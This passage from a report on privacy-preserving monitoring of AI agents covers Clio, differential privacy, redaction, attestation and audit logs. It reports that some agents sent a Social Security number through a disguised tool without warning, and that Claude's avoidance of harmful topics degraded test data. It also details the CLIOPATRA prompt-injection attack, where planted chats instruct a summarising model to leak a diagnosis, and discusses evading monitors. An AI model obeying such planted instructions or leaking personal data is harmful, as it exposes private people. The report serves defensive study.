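5. **Privacy check.** A model scores each summary from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes groups whose summaries contain private information.

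At the bank, such a system might report that agents asked 130 applicants for a second document because their payslips were in a foreign language.

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such topics explains some of the drop, partly because it made the test data worse. A safety monitor works mostly with this kind of material, so 84% is probably the better guide.

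They also measured leakage in 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the final summaries. Another model made these judgments. It had been right 98% of the time on a deliberately difficult test of 1,237 examples, about half of which the researchers had made by subtly adding invented private details to harmless summaries.

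Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81. The bank's runs are much longer, at roughly 250,000 tokens each if a step is 20 kilobytes. Reading a day's runs at the same price per token would cost about $625.

### Clio's safety runs drop some of the protections

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check. It can also link the results to individual accounts, and only a few authorised employees may see them. These changes make sense because the ordinary version would discard a small group of suspicious accounts.

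In this mode, Clio found a network of accounts generating keywords to manipulate search engines. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were asking for the same thing. Clio also showed that Anthropic's other monitors had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, possibly because the personal details in a CV look like an attempt to track someone. The bank should expect similar mistakes, since every onboarding run contains many such details.

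Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. That can't be true of the safety runs, because their results can be traced to accounts. Even in those runs, Clio only finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

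### An attack that turns the minimum group size into a signal

Clio relies largely on models following instructions to protect privacy, but other people can put their own instructions into the chats it analyses. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose an attacker wants to learn the diagnosis of a 47-year-old man who they know has trouble breathing. If Clio's minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats about a 47-year-old man with that symptom, so that the real man's chat can bring the group to 50. In those 49 chats, the attacker hides instructions for the summarising model to include the diagnosis in its summary.

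If the man's own chat joins the group, the group reaches 50 and Clio releases a summary that may name his illness. Otherwise, the group stays at 49 and Clio discards it. The attacker can therefore use the threshold meant to protect the man to tell whether the attack has worked.

The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using real public chats and artificial medical chats as targets. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attack identified the right disease for 39% of targets. A model that guessed from age, gender and one symptom was right for 22%. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was right.

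The attack gets harder as the dataset grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats but only 2% among 100,000. Clio normally analyses more chats than that, so the risk to any one person may be small. But across four families of models, the privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score.

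The models that ran the check reasoned that the summaries contained no names or addresses, and that age and gender were common details. That is reasonable for a reader who doesn't know the man, but someone who does can recognise him.

This dispute matters more now that people outside Anthropic use the results. In 2026, Anthropic let three research institutions run studies through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The institutions received only summaries, which Anthropic also reviewed by hand. A privacy audit of the pilot found no way to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider that a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could plant chats before a study. When they reported the attack, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk.

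Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system, and Kairouz helped develop Urania, a rival to Clio. But the tests are good evidence against relying on models to check other models' privacy. A forger attacking the bank this way would have to submit 49 applications and then see its internal reports. An employee might manage that, and publishing the reports would make it easier for outsiders.

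### Differential privacy and what it costs in accuracy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reveals. An analysis M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any outcome E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection; the smaller it is, the less one record can affect the results. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. To meet the limit, software adds random noise to its results. If the bank reported that 212 runs had failed instead of the true 210, nobody could tell from the total whether a particular applicant's run was among them.

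Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to summaries like Clio's. The software adds noise when it groups chats and again when it counts the chats in each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200, so one chat can affect at most five keyword counts, and the software adds noise to those counts too. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most common keywords, so an instruction hidden in a chat never reaches it.

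The noise removes a lot of detail. The researchers compared the topics in Urania's summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio that has no formal privacy protection. The table gives the total ε for all steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The first row with noise (ε = 17) offers very little formal protection, because one person's data could make an outcome 24 million times as likely. With ε = 5 the factor is about 148, but Urania has lost most of the topics, with the number of groups falling from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300.

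A better keyword list helps somewhat. At ε = 14, letting a model propose the keywords raised the share of topics from 46% to 59%. A model that compared the two kinds of summary chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, but both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated how well they described the original chats.

Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version with ε = 25, which is looser than any setting in the table. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. Some were wrong because the noise had added diseases that nobody in the group had. Noise could likewise make the bank's reports describe a fault that never occurred.

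Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people ask Nano Banana, its image tool, to create or edit pictures (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google system, in which a language model reads data from people's devices inside secure hardware and analysts see only noisy counts. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with several methods intended to improve on it, and leaves out most other tools because they don't guarantee privacy at every step.

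### Why differential privacy hides a single offender

The same formula limits how well a monitor can catch individuals. Let x be a day's data that include one harmful account, let x′ be the same data without it, and let E be the event that the analysis raises an alarm. The probability on the left is then the detection rate. The one on the right is the false positive rate, meaning the chance of an alarm when the harmful account is absent. If δ is small enough to ignore,

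detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor can catch at most 0.27% (2.718 × 0.1%) of single harmful accounts. An ε of 1 is realistic, since Google's system uses that value per user when it discovers topics, according to conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association.

Removing five coordinated accounts from the data one at a time can change the chance of an alarm by a factor of up to e^ε at each step. With ε = 1, the limit on that chance becomes e^5 × 0.1%, or about 15%.

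Suppose the bank counts payslips with a certain suspicious layout, which honest applicants never submit. It adds Laplace noise, a standard kind of random noise, to the count, with a scale of 1/ε = 1. To keep false alarms to 0.1%, it must ignore any noisy count below about 6.2.

| Forged payslips | Highest detection rate the formula allows | Detection rate of the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
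| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The formula's limit applies to every possible analysis of the data, and the simple count already reaches it for small groups, so a more sophisticated model couldn't do better there. But the bank would almost certainly catch the forger with 40 matching payslips from the earlier example, though the count wouldn't reveal who had submitted them. The bank would have to know which layout to count, or use some of its ε to find out.

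The limit depends on what counts as one record. If the bank compares a misbehaving account with the same account behaving well, that counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and the limit for a single account rises to 0.74%. Urania protects individual conversations rather than people, so a thief who sends 200 requests counts as 200 records, and the formula no longer prevents the monitor from detecting the thief. An honest customer with 200 conversations also gets much weaker protection than one with a single conversation.

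Differential privacy also applies only to what leaves the analysis. Software could read every run in full and stop a harmful one without telling anyone, and the bank could still publish differentially private statistics about the day. But an alert to staff that names a run is outside the guarantee. So is a short safety signal like OpenAI's, which hides the content of a request but still points to one customer. A company that wants to catch individuals needs a second channel with ordinary safeguards, such as strict access rules and human review.

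### Removing names before storage

Redaction replaces personal details with blanks or labels. The simplest tools search for fixed patterns, which works well for email addresses and passport numbers but badly for names. Microsoft's Presidio adds a model that recognises names, and some newer tools use large language models.

These tools still miss a lot of personal data. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several on descriptions of criminal cases, from which prosecutors wanted to remove anything that might reveal a suspect's race. The table shows how often each tool left at least one name in a case.

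| Tool | Cases with at least one missed name |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |

The researchers had built a competing tool, so these figures need independent confirmation. The first version of their tool leaked race-related information in 30% of cases before they improved it.

Rates per case also make the tools look worse than rates per name. If a case mentions names 20 times, a tool that catches nearly 95% of the mentions will still miss at least one in about two-thirds of such cases. But counting per case is right for privacy, because one missed name can identify the person throughout the case. If the bank's traces each contained 50 names and a tool missed 1% of them, about 40% of runs would still include a name.

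The bank can redact its applicants' names more reliably, because it already has each name from the form and software can search for that exact name and remove it. It doesn't already have the names of the partner on the electricity bill or the payroll clerk, so redaction is most likely to miss people who never dealt with the bank.

*RedactionBench* (2026) found that small language models trained for redaction did worse than even smaller models of older or more specialised designs. The bank could run models of that size on its own computers, so the unredacted text would never have to leave the bank. *RedactionBench* also treats privacy as depending on context. An employer's name, for example, is harmless in a list of local companies but revealing next to a salary.

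Removing too much is also a problem, because the monitor may need what the tool deletes. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) therefore measures both how many personal details a tool finds and how many business terms it leaves intact. The next table shows what the bank's monitor would lose. A consistent label replaces a name with the same code, such as "PERSON-1", everywhere it appears, and replaces each amount with a range.

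| What the monitor checks | With blanks | With consistent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sanctions search come before the account opening? | Yes, it can tell | Yes |
| Does a payslip contain hidden instructions? | Usually | Usually |
| Did the agent open the account for the right person? | No | Yes |
| Do 40 applicants have the same employer? | No | Only if labels stay the same across runs |
| Is a payment just below a reporting limit? | No | Only if the ranges are narrow |

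Labels that stay the same across runs let the bank follow a person from one trace to another. This improves detection but reduces privacy, because the data is only pseudonymised.

Some monitoring works almost as well on redacted text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with labels barely changed the method's accuracy, except for small drops in two of the six-agent arrangements. This shows that investigators can still assign responsibility after redaction, though it doesn't show that they can still recognise harm. The monitor built by Kahani and colleagues should also work fairly well on redacted text, because most of its rules work on labels.

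*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often perform better when they see less. It also tests a monitor that first extracts the relevant parts of a record and then judges only those. The first stage still reads the whole record, so this design protects people's data from anyone who sees only the second stage, but not from the software itself.

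The best order for the bank is to monitor first and redact afterwards. The live monitor then has the full data during the run. Only later searches and investigations are limited to redacted records, and the bank can still keep the originals of refused applications for appeals.

### Matching against a list of known threats

Private matching (private set intersection) lets two organisations find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. It is well suited to sanctions screening, where the screening company now receives every applicant's name and birth date, although almost none of the applicants are on its list.

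In one common method, the bank turns each applicant's details into a number H(x) with a public formula and scrambles it with a secret number a. The screening company scrambles the result again with its own secret, b. It does the same to its own list, in the opposite order. Because

(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a

the doubly scrambled values match if the original details match. (The calculation uses a special kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to find a or b.) The bank learns which applicants are on the list, and the company learns only how many it checked.

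This method takes far less computation than running a language model. If one scrambling step took a tenth of a millisecond, a list of a million entries would take less than two minutes on one processor, and the company could reuse most of the result. The method is also safer than exchanging ordinary hashes, because the data behind a hash is sometimes easy to guess.

Private matching still has serious limits as a monitor:

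- **It finds only exact matches.** The company has to add other spellings of each name, and a forger who changes one letter in a hidden instruction avoids a list of known instructions.
- **It finds only known threats.** A new kind of attack isn't on anyone's list.
- **A dishonest participant can enter guesses.** A bank that wanted to copy the list could submit thousands of names that aren't its applicants', so the company should limit the number of searches.
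- **One side can't see what the other is looking for.** If the screening company added journalists to the list, the bank would notice only when one of them applied.

The last problem helped end the best-known plan to use private matching on consumers. In 2021, Apple announced that it would compare photos against a list of known child-abuse images before people uploaded them to iCloud. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 of its photos matched. The cryptography would have hidden innocent photos from Apple, but it couldn't limit what was later added to the list. Critics warned that governments could demand that other images be added, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

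### Computing on data that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. In principle, a provider could run a monitor on the bank's traces without being able to read them. Each calculation adds a little error to the encrypted numbers, so the computer must regularly perform a slow clean-up step called bootstrapping. Much research, including *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), aims to make homomorphic encryption practical for language models.

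Running a monitor on homomorphically encrypted data is still far from practical. *CipherGenome* (2026) tested a DNA-reading model made up of many smaller networks, called experts. With standard homomorphic encryption on an ordinary processor, one expert needed at least 49 to 57 seconds per token. At that rate, a single expert would take nearly five months to process one of the bank's 250,000-token runs.

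The system that *CipherGenome* proposes is much faster, processing 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two high-end graphics processors. At that speed, one bank run would take 28 minutes, and a day's runs would keep about 390 processors busy around the clock. At $2 an hour each, the processors would cost the bank about $19,000 a day, over six times what the expensive model in the earlier example costs without encryption. The system also sends about 9 megabytes over the network per token, or more than 2 terabytes per run. The bank couldn't use this system today, although handling many runs together should reduce the cost, and figures for a DNA model are only a rough guide to a model that reads text.

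Multiparty computation splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different organisations, which calculate together without any of them seeing the original. In 2023, a system called PUMA ran a model with 7 billion parameters this way, taking about five minutes to produce one token. *Cachemir* (2026), a paper on encrypted text generation, lists PUMA among earlier research.

Both methods are much better suited to simple arithmetic. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it is the easiest kind of monitor to encrypt. If the bank ran an open model itself, it could encrypt the model's activations and have another company apply a secret probe to them. The company wouldn't see the applicant's data. Because the bank wouldn't see the probe, a dishonest employee there would find it harder to learn how to avoid detection.

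Adding up totals is easier still. Five banks could each split their count of suspicious requests into random pieces, letting them learn the total without learning one another's counts. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a similar service that uses encryption and secure hardware so that Google sees only totals for a population.

Such sums could help catch a thief who sends 40 requests with each of five stolen keys, a gap in the 2026 designs. By the earlier formula, the average risk score of 40 requests would be about 2.5 standard errors above normal, a level harmless traffic would reach in about one of every 180 groups of that size. The average for all 200 requests would be 5.7 standard errors above normal. The banks could add up their scores without sharing any requests if they could tell which requests belonged together, for example by privately matching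 network addresses. The scores still don't help if each request looks harmless on its own.

An encrypted monitor also needs a rule for who may read its result. Usually, only the owner of the data can decrypt it. If a provider ran an encrypted monitor on a customer's traces, the customer would see any alert first and could hide it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a check for jailbreaks in models that run on encrypted prompts, and any such check needs a rule of this kind. The provider and customer could split the decryption key so that neither could read the result alone, but a guilty customer might refuse to take part. The check could also block the model's answer automatically, which would stop the harm without revealing to the provider who had attempted it.

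The bank can already combine the cheaper techniques. It could use private matching to check sanctions lists, redact text before storing it, and add noise to the counts in any statistics it publishes. It could detect individual harmful runs with a live monitor that reads the text and then discards it. The costs in the table are for the bank's 10,000 runs a day.

| Technique | What stays hidden, and from whom | What it can still detect | Cost |
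|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the style of Clio | Individual runs, from people who read the summaries; a determined attacker may recover some details | Patterns across many runs, but not a single harmful run | About $625 a day at Clio's 2024 prices |
| Differentially private summaries, such as Urania's | Each record's influence, from anyone who sees the results; protection is weak when ε is large | Large patterns; at most 0.27% of single offenders with ε = 1 and 0.1% false alarms | Computing similar to Clio's, plus a large loss of detail |
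| Redaction before storage | Most names and numbers, from later readers and thieves | Everything during the live run; afterwards, mainly the order of steps and the type of data used | Low with small models, plus checks for missed names |
| Private matching | Everything that isn't on both lists, from the other organisation | Exact matches with known threats | Minutes of computing |
| Private totals across organisations | Each organisation's own figures, from the others | Patterns spread across several companies, if they agree what to count | Low for sums; minutes per token for a language model in 2023 |
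| Homomorphic encryption | The full text, from whoever runs the monitor | In principle, almost anything an ordinary monitor can detect | Low for a probe; roughly $19,000 a day for a full model, judging by *CipherGenome* |

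## How can an outsider prove what a monitor collects, keeps and deletes?

An outsider can get strong evidence of which software a monitor runs, and fairly good evidence of what that software collects and who reads the results. Deletion is harder to prove because nobody can show that a company has no other copy. The best substitute is to encrypt the records, keep the key in hardware that it can't be copied from, and then destroy the key. Every method requires the outsider to trust something, such as a chip maker's honesty or the completeness of a log.

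### The claims to check

Suppose the bank promises applicants that its monitor reads payslips only to look for hidden instructions, that only trained reviewers can open a flagged run, and that the bank deletes everything after 30 days. An auditor would have to split that promise into claims that evidence can support or disprove.

| Claim | Useful evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
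| Which fields the monitor collects | Reviewed code, planted test records, a sample of stored records | Another program copies the data before the monitor gets them |
| Who read them | An access log that nobody can change unnoticed | Someone used a route that the log doesn't cover |
| For what purpose | Rules that tie each field to a purpose; planted test records | A reviewer opens a file for a permitted reason, then uses it for something else |
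| When the bank deleted them | Destruction of the encryption key, with a date in the log | A readable copy exists elsewhere |
| Whether the software running is the software reviewed | Attestation | The hardware has a flaw, or its maker certified a false key |

Most of the other claims depend on the last one, because reviewing the code achieves little if the company runs different code. This can happen by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, on the company's system for handling private AI requests in its data centres, gives the example of a new software version that adds routine logging and captures sensitive data. Outside researchers normally have no way to notice such a change.

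### How attestation works

A dishonest program can claim to be an honest one, so an auditor can't rely on what the program reports about itself. Attestation gets the statement from the hardware instead. For the bank's monitor, it would work roughly like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip.
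2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Changing one line of code changes the measurement.
3. A program acting for the auditor sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurements, the random number and a public encryption key for that server. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording of an old one.
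5. The auditor's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the measurements against a list of versions that reviewers have examined.
6. If both match, the bank's systems encrypt traces with the server's public key, so that only the approved software can read them.

The last step lets attestation prevent a violation as well as reveal one. If an engineer installs a version with extra logging, its measurement won't be on the list, so the traces will stop arriving.

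Attestation doesn't show that the software is good. If reviewers overlooked a line that copies payslips to another server, the signature would still be valid. Attestation also covers only what the hardware measures. An AI monitor's behavior depends on its model and written instructions as well as its code, so the hardware has to measure all three. Otherwise, someone could add "also list each applicant's salary" to an approved monitor's instructions without the auditor seeing any change.

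Researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's design, notes that flaws in secure chips and graphics processors have leaked data from AI systems. Even if the chip is sound, the auditor has to trust its maker, which could certify a key held outside any chip and use it to sign anything with a signature that looks genuine. Attestation therefore moves the auditor's trust from the bank to the chip maker. This helps because the chip maker has much less interest than the bank in applicants' payslips.

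### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. After answering, the server deletes the request. Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote login, even for staff dealing with an outage, so only specified log entries and performance figures can leave a server.

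Outsiders can inspect much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run a slightly modified copy of the server software, try to break it, and check that the public log is consistent. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one an auditor would most want to read, the filter that controls which log entries may leave a server. It offers up to $1 million for a way to take over a server remotely, $250,000 for access to users' requests outside the protected system, and $50,000 for data exposed by a configuration mistake.

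A phone may, however, trust a release for up to three months before outsiders can examine it, because Apple promises to publish each one within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update is available. Since nobody can remove a release from the log without detection, researchers would eventually find a bad version, but by then it might have exposed many requests.

Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so users had to trust one company at nearly every point. Before Apple released any code, Trail of Bits praised the design but warned that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple did have an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks on new servers.

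In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak user data now depends on at least two independent suppliers, so one dishonest chip maker could no longer deceive a user's device on its own. Apple also keeps an append-only list of every Google machine in the system, and it is still the only party that approves the software. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple would phase in the protections during a summer preview.

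### Adapting the design to a monitor

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is easier to check than a monitor would be, because Apple promises that it keeps nothing and sends its answer only to the user. A monitor often needs to keep some history, and it has to alert someone other than the person whose data it read.

Publishing the software is also riskier for a monitor. Apple's privacy protections don't depend on keeping the design secret, but a forger who could download the bank's monitor could adjust a payslip until it passed. The bank could publish the code that stores records, deletes them and sends alerts, while keeping the detection model secret. The published code would limit the model to one signal per run, chosen from a fixed list. With 16 possible signals, each run would release at most four bits of information, whereas a nine-digit passport number needs about 30. An outsider could then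 confirm the four-bit limit without learning how the model decides. The outsider would still have to test the model to find out whether it treats applicants with foreign payslips fairly.

Strict limits on logging can make a monitor worse. Trail of Bits warns that Apple's engineers may not notice when users' requests drift away from the model's training data, which can make the model less accurate. At the bank, forgers might change their methods, and the monitor might start to miss their forgeries without anyone noticing. Weekly counts of each signal would give the engineers some warning without revealing any payslips.

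Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI who hold their own encryption keys could likewise release them only to scanning software that passes attestation.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Attestation identifies the software, but the bank also has to account for what its staff do. Its access log might record that reviewer 12 opened run 4821 at 10:42 to settle an alert. An administrator who had looked up a neighbour's salary would want to delete the log entry showing it.

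A transparency log uses a hash tree to make such a deletion visible. The software calculates a hash of each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. The root is 32 bytes however long the log is, and changing any entry changes it. If the bank sends the root to an auditor every evening, the auditor can tell if anyone later alters that day's entries.

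The tree also makes it cheap to prove that one entry is present. The auditor combines the entry's hash with its neighbour's, combines the result with the neighbouring hash on the next level, and continues up to the root. This takes one extra hash for each level of the tree. For the bank's 500,000 daily steps, the number of levels is

log₂(500,000) ≈ 18.9, rounded up to 19

so the proof needs 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other 499,999 entries.

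A similar short proof shows that the log is append-only, meaning that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest bank could still keep two versions of the log and send two auditors different roots, so the auditors have to compare roots or the bank has to publish them.

An append-only log is a bad place for personal data, because removing a name would break the proofs. The bank should store each entry outside the log, hash it together with a long random number, and put only the hash in the log's tree. Once the bank deletes the entry and the random number, nobody can work out the entry from the hash, even by guessing.

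A hash tree can't reveal an event that nobody logged, because the root fixes only the entries that the bank put in the log. If an administrator copied the neighbour's file directly from a backup disk, every proof would still succeed. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the unlogged copy never received a number.

To find such gaps, the auditor has to compare the log with someone else's records. If the screening company billed the bank for 10,400 searches and the bank's log shows 10,000, something is missing. A stronger protection is to keep the data encrypted and let only attested software decrypt it, and only after writing a log entry. To read a file without leaving a record, an employee would then have to break that system or find an unencrypted copy.

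### Why nobody can prove deletion

The bank can prove that it has a record by producing it, but it can't show an auditor anything that proves it doesn't have one. Because copying a file leaves no mark on the original, a bank with a secret copy could still show the auditor an empty database, a signed certificate or a log entry marked "deleted".

Deletion is easier to prove if the bank encrypts each trace with a separate key and destroys that key after 30 days. Every encrypted copy of the trace then becomes unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and copies already stolen. The auditor only has to establish that nobody copied a 32-byte key, instead of searching for copies of a large file. Secure hardware can provide good evidence of this if the chip created the key and attested software erases it on schedule without ever exporting it.

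Apple uses a simple version of this. Each time a PCC server restarts, its security chip creates new random keys for the server's storage and doesn't save the old ones, so nobody can read what the server wrote before. Between restarts, users depend on the software to delete each request properly.

The bank couldn't copy this exactly, because a restart would destroy records it still needed. With a separate key for each run, it could set a different deletion date for each applicant. It could destroy one key early after an erasure request and keep another while a refused applicant appealed. A 30-day window would need 300,000 keys, which would take up less than 10 megabytes.

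Destroying keys has some limits:

- **Readable copies.** It does nothing about a payslip that a reviewer pasted into an email, or a photograph of a screen.
- **Several people in one trace.** The partner and the payroll clerk appear in the applicant's trace, under the applicant's key. To erase only the partner's details, the bank would need a separate key for them, and software that had recognised them in the first place.
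- **Trained models.** An AI model retains some of its training data in its weights. Trail of Bits points to research showing that nobody can formally prove, just by questioning a model, that it has "unlearned" something. If the bank had trained its monitor on old payslips, destroying the keys wouldn't remove what the monitor had learned from them.

### Proving a rule without showing the records

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The bank would first send the auditor the root of its log, which commits the bank to the data. The bank could then prove that each of the day's 10,000 runs included a sanctions search before the account opening, without showing the auditor any of them. The guarantee is mathematical, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

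More complicated calculations take more computation to prove. Comparing the order of a few tool names is simple, so the bank could probably prove that comparison for every run. Proving that a particular language model produced a given verdict takes far more computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed about 2,000 tokens correctly.

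At that rate, a proof for one of the bank's 250,000-token runs would take about 30 hours. If a processor cost $2 an hour, proofs for a day's runs would cost roughly $600,000, compared with $3,000 for running the expensive model from the earlier example. Newer systems are faster but have mostly dealt with small models. In 2025, zkGPT produced a proof in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about a hundredth as many parameters. For now, the bank should use zero-knowledge proofs for simple rules about its log, and attestation to show which model it runs.

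Like the log, a zero-knowledge proof can't reveal a run that the bank left out before it sent the root. The bank could still truthfully prove that every run in the log followed the rule.

### Planting test records

An auditor can also submit invented applicants, give each of them details that exist nowhere else, and see where those details turn up:

- To check which fields the bank stores, the auditor includes a line for union dues on a payslip. If the bank claims to remove such lines, the amount shouldn't appear in any stored trace.
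- To check the purpose, the auditor gives each invented applicant a separate email address. An advertisement sent to that address shows that somebody used the data for marketing.
- To check deletion, the auditor waits until the 30 days are over and then requests a copy of the applicant's data. If the bank sends the trace, it has kept it too long.

Finding the planted details where they shouldn't be is very strong evidence that files were copied, but not finding them is weak evidence that none were. Suppose an employee secretly copies 6% of applicants' files. If the auditor has planted 50 applicants, there is about a 95% chance that the employee has copied at least one of them. But the auditor will find out only if someone uses the copy in a way the auditor can detect, such as writing to a planted applicant's address.

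The bank has to agree to the test, because invented documents should fail its identity checks and submitting them without permission could be fraud. The employees who let the documents through must not tell the team that runs the monitor. Otherwise, the team could set the monitor to treat test cases differently, as Volkswagen's software did when it detected an emissions test.

Apple has made this kind of cheating harder by having an outside company hide the user's network address and by routing requests with information that doesn't identify the user. Apple meant this to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server, but it would also make an auditor harder to single out. The bank's monitor reads names and documents, so its auditor would have to rely on making the invented applicants look ordinary.

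### How many records an auditor should read

To learn how the bank handles real applicants' data, the auditor has to look at some real records. If a share p of the records break a rule, the chance that n records chosen at random all comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding a violation, the auditor must read 299 records if 1% break the rule and 2,995 if 0.1% do. At five minutes per record, that takes about 25 hours in the first case and 250 in the second.

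The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the sample needed for a 1% rate rises from 299 to 373.

The auditor should choose which entries to check only after receiving the root of the log. The bank then has to supply those exact entries, each with its 608-byte proof, and can't substitute more favorable ones. The proofs for 299 entries total about 180 kilobytes. If the bank can't produce an entry, the auditor should count it as a violation unless its deletion date had passed.

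Random checks would rarely catch a single act of misuse. If one of 500,000 log entries showed an employee looking up a neighbour, the auditor would have to check 475,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding it. Software can check simple facts about every entry, such as whether a reviewer opened a file that had no alert. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the reason a reviewer gave was true.

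Reading 299 full traces would show the auditor the details of about 900 people, by the earlier estimate. Entries from the access log would show far less, so the auditor should start with those and request full traces only where something looks wrong.

### Two systems that check agents against privacy rules

Software can check every entry only if someone has turned the privacy rules into a form it can apply. Two research systems do this while agents run.

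*AudAgent* describes a tool that runs on the user's computer and compares what an agent does with a company's published privacy policy. Four language models read the policy separately, and each lists the types of data the company collects and the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. The tool keeps only the data types listed by at least three models. If each model were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, an item with three votes out of four would be correct about 94% of the time. The researchers accept that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

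While the agent works, Microsoft's Presidio scans the agent's messages to the model and to outside tools for personal data. AudAgent then checks each item against the policy and any rules the user has added, and it can block a message that breaks them. In one demonstration, an agent tried to send a friend's personal email address to a search tool, which the user had forbidden, and AudAgent flagged the message.

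The researchers also asked four agents to process a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents based on Claude and Gemini used it without warning. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. AudAgent has a built-in rule that blocks all such attempts that it detects.

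Detecting personal details is the weak point. AudAgent found 75% of them in one set of 100 test prompts and 52% in a harder set. It took nearly four seconds to start up, then added between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to a task.

AudAgent's check on retention is also very limited. The tool measures the time between an item's first appearance and its next one. If a company stored an email address for two years without using it in the agent's messages, AudAgent wouldn't detect it.

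Kahani and colleagues start from a policy that a person writes for a particular agent. The policy lists the agent's purposes and the types of data that each one needs. Their monitor then applies four rules, on consent, purpose, data minimisation and erasure. The minimisation rule is

C(e) ⊆ N(e)

where C(e) is the set of data types in a tool call e, and N(e) is the set that the policy lists as necessary for that call's purposes. If a refund needs only an email address and an order number, a call that also contains a birth date breaks the rule. The erasure rule forbids the agent to disclose a person's identifier at any point after that person has asked for deletion.

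The researchers wrote the same rules in three forms, which is the most useful feature for an outsider. The first runs inside the live monitor. An auditor can run the second on stored traces with standard software, without relying on the bank's verdicts. The third is in a formal logic that a separate program can check. The auditor's version agreed with the live one on all 720 test traces, and the formal version agreed with it on all 400 that the researchers compared.

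This agreement shows that the three versions apply the same rules, but those rules could still be wrong about what the law requires. The researchers gave a separate AI model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 violations. Its judgments matched their test of what counts as a violation in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent.

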